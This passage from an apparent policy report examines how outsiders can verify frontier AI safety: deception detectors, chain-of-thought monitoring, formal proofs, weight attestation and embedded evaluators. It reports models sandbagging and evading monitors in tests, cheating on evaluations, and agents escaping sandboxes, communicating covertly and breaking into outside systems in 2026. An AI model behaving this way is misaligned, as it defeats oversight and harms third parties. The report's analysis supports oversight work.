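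A well-practised behaviour might not show up in the lens. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that misbehaviour could become automatic in the same way, so it could be present even when the lens shows no sign of it.

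### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar cases

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a response was a lie. Fine-tuning changes the whole model's behaviour instead of fitting a small probe to its activations, but it has the same problem of generalisation. On kinds of lie that appeared in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model.

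The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each setting. A detector trained on models that said they couldn't read pictures made of text also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve claiming to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. This is a serious gap for capability thresholds, because a verifier most needs a detector when a model may be hiding a dangerous ability that nobody has seen it use.

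Linear probes have a similar weakness. Some detect lies well in models told to lie but do little better than chance on models trained to lie.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and it then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, the team shifted from trying to explain entire networks to partial methods that it could test on practical safety problems. Regulators should apply a similar standard and expect any method meant to reveal how a model works to outperform a simple probe or a well-written prompt before anyone relies on it.

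### The missing answer key

Researchers can score a deception detector only if they already know which responses are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks clear examples of the deception that matters most, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

A false statement can have other causes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, as a stick insect misleads predators without planning to. A model may also be playing a role. In one common test, its instructions cast it as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as though writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those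 in the test, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Instructions can change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini then introduces itself as Qwen, it is saying something false but may not be lying.

Better labelling helps only up to a point. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck their labels with full information about each case, and about a quarter of the labels changed. EleutherAI, a research group, reviewed a lie-detection contest and noted that the lies mostly concerned facts a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. A misleading judgement about which evidence matters is much harder to label.

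A verifier can therefore estimate how often a detector raises false alarms on responses that are almost certainly honest, but not how often it misses natural deception. A detector that catches 95 per cent of planted lies might catch 95 per cent of natural ones or almost none. Planted flaws are still useful for comparing methods. A regulator could secretly mix flawed models with ordinary ones and refuse to rely on an auditor who can't tell them apart. Passing would show that the auditor can find those kinds of flaws, and the regulator would need to keep changing the flaws.

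*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods using a model's internals are still more promising than monitoring its outputs, because output monitoring has structural limits. That is a good reason to fund the research, but the examples are still missing, and lawmakers drafting a law that needs evidence now can't assume that researchers will find them.

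### The model's written reasoning

Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour that the final answer conceals. A model often needs to write down intermediate steps on difficult tasks, so a complicated plan to deceive may appear there too. Smith and colleagues report that the most sophisticated deception they know of in current models relies on written reasoning, but they add that researchers might be unable to detect deception that doesn't.

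Gizmodo reports that monitoring models' written reasoning has helped OpenAI reduce misbehaviour, and that in 2025 several of its researchers co-wrote a paper calling this safeguard valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra support that warning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the company found monitoring significantly less effective for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of output.

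OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and its tests suggested that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. These results make clean reasoning weaker evidence than it was for earlier models, especially on capability tests, but they don't show that Astra evades monitors without being told to.

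Developers could weaken this evidence further by changing how models compute. Astra uses a looped design, which runs activations through the same layers several times, letting the model compute more before it writes anything. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

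Probes that read a model's activations may not be a good replacement for monitors that read its written reasoning, because researchers often use that reasoning to label the probes' training examples. They would then label any deception that the model doesn't write down as "honest". The resulting probe might learn to recognise written plans to deceive, and fail in the same cases as the monitors.

### Can anyone prove that a network is safe?

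Formal verification would avoid the need for labelled examples by proving that a network meets a condition for every input in a defined set. The condition has the form:

for every input *x* in the set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) is in the set *Y*

Researchers have done this for small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues studied a collision-avoidance system for aircraft made of 45 networks, each with 300 units. They proved properties that no number of test flights could establish. For example, several of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

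Each of the 300 units either passes on its input or outputs zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Katz and colleagues' software could rule out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

Faster methods calculate the range of values that each unit could take, but less precisely. Suppose two units both output the same number *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges would conclude that it lies between −1 and 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything. Researchers have used refined versions of these methods on image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly to prove that a tiny change to a picture won't change its label.

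Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small networks, built like language models, that pick the largest number from a list. They found that understanding how a network worked made the proofs shorter, which suggests that interpretability could help verification. Nobody has shown that this approach scales to a model that can write software or discuss virology.

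More computing power wouldn't solve the problem of stating what to prove. The aircraft condition is a formula about distances, speeds and a fixed list of possible advice. "Does not help anyone make a nerve agent" has no such formula, because the same chemistry might help a pesticide maker or a poisoner, and an answer that is harmless alone might complete someone's plan. People also disagree about how much harmless work a model may refuse for the sake of safety. A developer could define "safe" as whatever a particular filter accepts, but a proof would then inherit the filter's mistakes.

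### Designs that come with a guarantee

Some researchers want to build systems whose outputs are easier to verify than the model that produced them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a design with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. In a power grid, for example, an untrusted AI could propose a control program along with a proof that voltages will stay within limits. A small, well-understood program would check the proof before anyone ran the control program.

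Proofs are attractive because people can check them without knowing the AI's goals. A deceptive model's proofs would have to be as valid as an honest model's, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The guarantee would also cover rare situations that testing might miss.

Critics object that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but not for how a person will use advice or how a new virus will spread. Supporters can use probabilities where they lack certainty, but someone still has to justify those probabilities. A specification can leave out a harm nobody thought of, and an attacker may act in ways the world model doesn't include. Developers would also have an incentive to release a general assistant without a proof while competitors were still working on theirs.

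These objections are strong against a guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot but weaker against one for the software that confines it, since engineers can state precisely which files or network connections a program may reach. Programmers completed a proof of this general kind in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. It covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. AI that writes proofs could reduce that work, and a verified sandbox would give a developer better grounds for claiming that a model can't escape. The proof would still depend on the chips working as specified, so it wouldn't rule out an escape through a hardware flaw.

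## How can an outsider confirm which model was trained, tested and deployed?

To pair compute rules with safety checks, an outsider has to confirm that the declared training run produced the tested model and that customers are using that same model. A compute record for a different run is useless, as is a sound evaluation of a model other than the one deployed.

The trained, tested and deployed models can differ without any dishonesty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers often keep modifying a model after outside testers have had access. Their report, written at MIRI, is mainly about rival states checking each other, but a domestic regulator could use most of the same methods on a company.

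### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single weight in a trillion gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A developer can therefore share a hash that identifies its model's weights without sharing the weights themselves.

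If the tested model and the deployed model have the same hash, their weights are identical. But a company that computes the deployed model's hash itself could hash the tested file instead and run a different model.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a hash doesn't show how much the model has changed. Rounding the weights to make a model cheaper to run changes the hash as completely as replacing the model would. Good capability testing also causes mismatches, because testers want a version without refusals, like the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR received, and fine-tuning away the refusals changes the weights.

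Scher and Thiergart suggest audit trails that cryptographically record every change to a model, much as programmers track versions of their software. A trail could show that the tested and deployed models came from the same parent model through a few small changes, but not that those changes are harmless, since cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

### Attestation by the chip

Some chips can compute the hash themselves, inside a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of the processor that the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system, can't read or alter. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. When the environment loads a model, it hashes the weights and the code that runs them, then signs the result with the key. An inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the evaluation.

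A valid attestation proves that a chip with that key loaded that model and code. The inspector still has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's firmware and the secrecy of the key. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements about what the chip is running. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several attacks that broke Intel's version of these environments. Scher and Thiergart add that NVIDIA didn't design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. That weakness matters less with a company than with a state, because a company's staff would have to tamper with its chips and keep quiet about it.

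Scale has been another obstacle, because in 2024 the environment on NVIDIA's H100 worked only for a model running on a single chip, and the largest models need many. NVIDIA had said it would lift this limit in a later generation.

Attestation also covers only the chips that provide it, so a company could run the approved model on attested servers and a different one elsewhere. A regulator could make this riskier for the company by requiring a signed receipt with every answer and using the service anonymously to check the receipts.

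### Running tests inside the protected environment

A tester can run the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the tester supplies encrypted questions, and both approve the program that combines them, which outputs only the score. This prevents the developer from training the model on the questions and the tester from leaking the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have built a prototype with existing chips.

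The signed result proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but whether that score reflects the model's ability still depends on the test. A model can sandbag (deliberately underperform) inside the environment as easily as outside it, and a small token budget will make it look just as weak.

The arrangement works best for fixed sets of questions. Thorough testers also fine-tune a model, examine its internals and change their plans as they learn more, and both sides would have to approve the code for all of this work. Scher and Thiergart think it may be better to have inspectors do it in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors would need another way to confirm that they had received the right model.

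### Re-running a sample of answers

Suppose a regulator tested a model in March and wants to know in June whether the public service still uses it. The simplest check is to repeat the test through the service and compare the scores. This needs no special hardware, but it isn't very sensitive. If the original scored 80 per cent and a substitute would score 75 per cent, the regulator needs about 1,100 fresh questions in each round for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The check would also miss a model altered only to respond to a secret phrase, because its score would stay the same.

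An auditor with access to the approved weights can check logged answers by recomputing them. The auditor picks prompts from the log at random and runs them through the weights, using the same settings and random numbers that the service used to choose among likely words. If long answers match exactly, the approved weights almost certainly produced them. The auditor still has to trust that the log is complete and shows what users received, so it helps to collect some answers from users directly.

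Honest answers may fail to match, because chips round numbers differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in which a chip has to work out:

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so a chip can lose the 0.001 when adding it to 65,504, but can keep it if the two large numbers cancel first. A language model does billions of such additions for each word. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

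An auditor could accept small differences, but a dishonest provider might hide a harmful change within the tolerance. Badash and colleagues avoid needing a tolerance by imitating the chip. They fed it chosen numbers to learn the order in which it adds and where it rounds, then reproduced its matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The results matched exactly in every test, across three generations of NVIDIA chips and three number formats. The provider can keep its normal software for these multiplications, as long as the auditor knows which chip ran them. Matrix multiplication is most of a model's work, but re-running a whole answer also requires copying the other operations exactly.

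### Checking a training run from its records

Matching fingerprints and answers can show which model a company is using, but not how it trained that model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. He built on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for proving that a developer had trained a model it claimed to own. Shavit's version would work roughly like this:

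1. Before training, the developer commits to its settings and the order of its data by recording their hashes.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. The chips also record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments.
3. Afterwards, the developer submits a transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints that accounts for what the chips recorded.
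4. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, retrains from it on the stated data, and confirms that the result is close to the next checkpoint.

The verifier can then compare the final checkpoint with the deployed model's fingerprint. The retraining would take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier wouldn't need to see the developer's data.

Shavit would also require every run to start from random weights generated from a known seed. Without this rule, a developer could keep each reported run below a compute threshold by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Verifying the transcript would therefore help enforce the threshold as well as identify the model.

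Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a provably secure version of this scheme. Researchers had already forged records that passed the original proof-of-learning check. A developer hiding a forbidden run might also spend more on a forgery than the run cost. Reinforcement learning causes a further problem, which has grown since 2023. The model generates training data as it learns, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. A verifier might instead re-run some of the model's logged attempts to confirm that the checkpoint from that time produced them.

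### How many training steps should a verifier re-run?

A training step is one adjustment of the weights. Suppose 1 per cent of the steps in a transcript are false and the verifier re-runs 300 at random. The chance of catching at least one false step is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The length of the run barely matters. Re-running 300 steps of a 100,000-step run would repeat 0.3 per cent of the work. If the full run used 10²⁶ FLOP, which Heim and Koessler priced at $70 million in 2024, this would cost about $210,000.

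The real cost would be higher, because the verifier has to start from a saved checkpoint. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier replays about 50 steps to check a single step. Checking 300 steps means replaying about 15,000, which would cost around $10 million. More frequent checkpoints reduce this cost, but each can take up terabytes of storage.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every false step. If rounding differences hide half of them, the chance of catching at least one falls to 78 per cent.

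Sampling is unlikely to catch rare changes. If only 10 of the 100,000 steps are false, 300 checks have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one. Ten false steps could be enough for an attacker, because a few poisoned examples can give a model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. A clean sample is therefore much better evidence for a claim about the total compute or most of the data than for a claim that nobody secretly added anything.

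### Making training repeatable

Rounding differences are a bigger problem in training a model than in generating answers, because each training step builds on the one before. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes pairs of short training runs with the same starting model, random seed and settings. Their measured errors matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward. As the title suggests, these differences can affect safety, so a verifier can't retrain a model from scratch and treat the copy as the original.

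*SciCheck* (2026) checks whether a training record looks like one from a genuine run, and re-runs only short stretches to see if the results match the record within a tolerance. This is practical, but the tolerance again makes some cheating possible.

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did this in *OPEN-1B* (2026) for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using software made by their employer, Gensyn. The software makes every chip add numbers in the same order and round in the same way, and it fixes the order of the data however many chips are in use. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, such as an Apple computer or one with an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card, and get exactly the same result. One person couldn't replay the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered them all. That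 could catch even a handful of poisoned steps.

Training with exact repeatability was about five times slower than training with well-optimised ordinary software on the same 48 chips. At that ratio, a $70 million run would cost $350 million, though the ratio could be quite different on a larger cluster with faster connections. Gensyn had the budget to train OPEN-1B on only about a tenth of the data used for a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B did worse on benchmarks. A company with secret data also couldn't rely on volunteers. It would need a trusted cluster like Shavit's, where a government would have to pay to re-run enough of the training to find rare changes.

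### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running a model requires access to its weights or a trusted place to run them. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither, because it can convince someone that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which serves as a fingerprint. When the model answers a user's prompt, the developer also sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt.

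A user who checks a cryptographic proof doesn't have to trust the developer's chips, and the check is fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an established system called zkLLM on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Creating the proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds.

*Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The third column below shows the resulting time for 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token.

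| System | Proving time per parameter and token | Time for 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 30.2 picoseconds | 50 minutes | Yes |
| FlashProve | 0.56 picoseconds | 56 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds | 48 to 75 seconds | No |

The systems ran on different chips, which explains part of the difference. Long prompts would also add more overhead than the table suggests. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a much slower speed, 150 seconds per token, for a system called zkPyTorch with an 8-billion-parameter model.

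Producing the same 1,000 tokens without a proof takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a fifth of a second at an H100's rated speed. FlashProve's proof takes 56 seconds, roughly 280 times as long. A company couldn't attach a proof to each of a billion answers a day, but it could do so for a random sample. One chip could produce 300 proofs in less than five hours. If they were all valid, a regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the approved model produced at least 99 per cent of the answers. The company would have to commit to its answers before the regulator chose the sample.

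Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for 512 tokens of work with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same machine.

Some proof systems prove a slightly different computation from the one the developer would normally run. zkLLM, for example, replaces some of the model's functions with approximations. A verifier would have to confirm that the version used in the proof behaves like the ordinary one, including on safety tests.

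### Chips that can stop a training run

Petrie and colleagues propose chips that could enforce a rule as well as prove compliance with it. In their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a tamper-proof enclosure contains the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that all data passes through on its way in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

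The guarantee processor would count the compute used to produce each intermediate result and attach a signed receipt with the total. Adding up receipts from thousands of chips could prove that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing the exact total. The processor could also stop the run at a set limit.

The same mechanism could link compute rules to capability thresholds. Chips would require the developer to run specified evaluations at regular intervals during a large training run, and would block further training if the developer skipped one or the model scored above the threshold. This would remove the delay between a dangerous result and a decision to act on it, and would prevent anyone at the company from ignoring the result to meet a deadline.

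But the rule would be only as reliable as its automatic test. OpenAI relied partly on expert-led attacks to judge GPT-6 Astra, and METR had to decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. A chip can't make such judgements. It would be safer if a high score paused training until people had reviewed the evidence, and a low score didn't count as permission to release the model.

Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to make evaluations work when a developer has trained its model to underperform. They are confident that some version of the hardware is feasible, but think high physical security could take several years to achieve. Their co-author David Dalrymple originally imagined chips that enforced agreed rules automatically and reported nothing to anyone. The group judged this probably infeasible, at least at first, because many safety properties cannot be defined precisely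 enough for a chip to check. Trusting an untried device completely would also be unjustified, so inspectors would still need to know where the chips are and visit some of them.

Some facts would remain undetectable by any chip. A search for software flaws looks the same whether its purpose is to fix them or to exploit them. Developers could also evade a limit by training several smaller models and combining them into one system. And if the weights leave the protected chips unencrypted, someone can train them further elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues think this further training is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they suggest setting cautious limits on what may leave the chips. On that estimate, officials who wanted to prevent capabilities beyond those of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would have to restrict the release of weights from models trained with about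 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026, including these guarantee processors. His summary table lists eight as deployable now in at least one form, mostly ways to monitor chips or restrict access to them. The six mechanisms for verifying claims are much less advanced:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
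| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial technology; requires R&D to resist states |
| Attestation of a whole AI workload | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Several parties' signatures needed to start a run | Speculative |

Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, based on earlier estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four for widespread use. He therefore warns legislators against writing laws as though these mechanisms already existed. He also thinks chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms in new chips.

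The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and some already look dated. Ansari uses "requires R&D" only for mechanisms without a working prototype, but Gensyn published an exactly repeatable training run five months later. His doubts about attestation are based partly on the single-chip limit, which he took from older sources. Neither point changes the outlook for agreements between states, because Gensyn's model is tiny by frontier standards and lifting the single-chip limit wouldn't protect chips from physical attack.

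Ansari's most useful advice is to match the security to the opponent. For a company, security only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state can break into its own chips, so the realistic aim is to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find. A domestic regulator could start now with hashes, inspections and re-run samples, and add stronger attestation when it becomes available.

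### What these checks leave out

A model could still give someone working instructions for a nerve agent after checks confirm that its training records are genuine, the tested weights match the deployed weights, and the answers come from those weights. These checks establish only which model it is and what the developer did. Even OPEN-1B's complete records don't remove the model's biases, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, though they let an auditor see exactly what data went into it.

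A developer can also make a product more capable after testing by giving the model new tools, which leaves the hash of the weights unchanged. A hash of both the weights and the surrounding software would change when tools were added, but it would also change with every minor bug fix. The law would have to state which changes require a new evaluation, such as new tools, a much larger token budget or the removal of a filter.

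The checks also don't cover copies that other people modify. An altered copy running on unmonitored chips has no attestation, and its fingerprint matches nothing on file. The developer's evidence about the original remains valid, but officials who find the copy have to test it as a new model.

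## Who makes the checks, when, and with what access?

Most of the checks described so far need something that only the developer can supply, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, training records, or logs of internal use. An outsider's conclusions therefore depend on how much the developer hands over, and on whether it does so before the model can cause harm. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, mostly on terms the companies set.

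### What each level of access can support

| Access | What the checker gets | Claims it can support | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Answers to the checker's own prompts | The model has an ability; the safeguards stop the attacks tried | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Documents | Test reports, policies, training and incident records | The developer followed its stated process | Whether the records are complete and true |
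| Partial internals | Raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusals | The model lacks an ability, within a stated margin of error | Aims the model doesn't write down |
| Full weights | The whole model, to fine-tune and to study from inside | The same, with more confidence; leads on hidden aims | How the company uses the model |
| Presence inside the company | Staff, internal systems, logs of internal use | The safeguards cover internal use; the company acts on warnings | Whatever the company withholds |

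Testers can show that a model has an ability through chat alone, but the blind auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that chat alone is a weak basis for claims about a model's hidden aims.

An evaluator can have one kind of access to a model without having the others. Anyone can download the full weights of Kimi K3, but that doesn't give them the right to question Moonshot's staff or read its training records. METR's team at Anthropic can work alongside staff but can't see the models' architecture.

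It makes sense to choose which safety claim to check before deciding what access the check needs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this, with each assessment trying to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Two of the claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI need different access, and questioning the finished model would not settle either of them. Apollo needs the training data and a record of changes to the training to judge whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, and it needs logs of internal use to judge whether models have attempted subversion during that use.

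### What evaluators receive now

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

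SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, gets much less access than METR. It is in the lowest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier provides more information and lets evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. A reassuring report from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than one from the other tiers, because Anthropic could have blocked an alarming report.

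OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to thezvi, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and sets its own priorities within it. Apollo is sending six people for four months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will monitor training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

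These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

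The list of approved staff may matter more than the missing Slack account. An engineer who thinks the monitoring is inadequate is less likely to tell an evaluator if management will hear about it first. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to report this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

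For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

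In a response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with two government institutes, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, and that outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. This access is enough for capability tests before release, but it does not let an institute see what the company does with its models internally.

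### When a check can fall

Before training, there is no model to test, so a regulator can check only the developer's plans, such as how much compute the run will use and when the developer will stop to run evaluations.

During training, evaluators can compare checkpoints and read transcripts of what the model did to earn its scores. In July 2026, for example, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release checkpoints, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Such a comparison can show when a fault appeared, whereas an evaluator with only the finished model would have to guess which stage of training caused it.

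The next opportunity for a check is before the company starts using the model internally. Existing practice is weakest at this stage, although the stakes can be high. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind the speed-up were unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September and October. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves little weight, but it suggests that staff were using the model heavily.

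METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A regulator who saw only the company's compute records, or who waited for public releases, would have had no sign of the acceleration.

Outside testing traditionally happens before release, and companies often allow very little time for it. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A policy specialist at Palisade Research, which also tests models, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

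A law can require a new check whenever the developer makes a large change to a released product, but small changes accumulate, so it should also require checks at fixed intervals. The results of these periodic checks can be out of date by the time they are published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, by which time Anthropic had trained at least two more models.

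### Would a check have caught the incidents of 2026?

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, they found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and hundreds eventually joined an attack that lasted several days. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test.

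A check at release would have come too late, because the model involved was still internal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself. The useful check would have come before the evaluation started and would have covered whether the agents could reach the internet or each other, and who would notice if they did.

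METR's finding in June that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests was also a warning. Sol may not have been the model that attacked Hugging Face, but a company that knows its models cheat should expect the next one to try, and should strengthen the isolation before running a hacking test. METR's finding came with no requirement to do so.

Anthropic misconfigured some cybersecurity tests, and Claude models reached the open internet from environments that should have had no connection to it. The models then got into the real systems of three organisations. Someone needed to inspect the test environment, for instance by trying to connect to an outside address from it before running a capable model there. More evaluation of the models wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the evaluations themselves exposed outsiders to harm.

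Testing a model for dangerous abilities is therefore a form of internal use, in which the tester tries to get the model to be as dangerous as it can. A law that requires more of these tests will also create more chances for this kind of accident, so it should require the developer to have an independent person confirm that the test is isolated before it starts, and to stop it automatically if unexpected network traffic appears.

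Investigating afterwards is no substitute for earlier checks, as METR and Redwood Research learned at OpenAI. They sent two METR staff and one Redwood researcher. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team first had two days on site, and that two later invitations brought the total to six. That is at most 18 person-days, compared with roughly 500 for Apollo's four-month pilot. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. The team still produced the best public account of how the agents under investigation behaved, but investigating hundreds of cooperating agents thoroughly takes far more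 time.

By October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents. Its proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether training conditions encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An investigator outside the company can only read transcripts, and only if the company shares them.

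### From voluntary pledges to law

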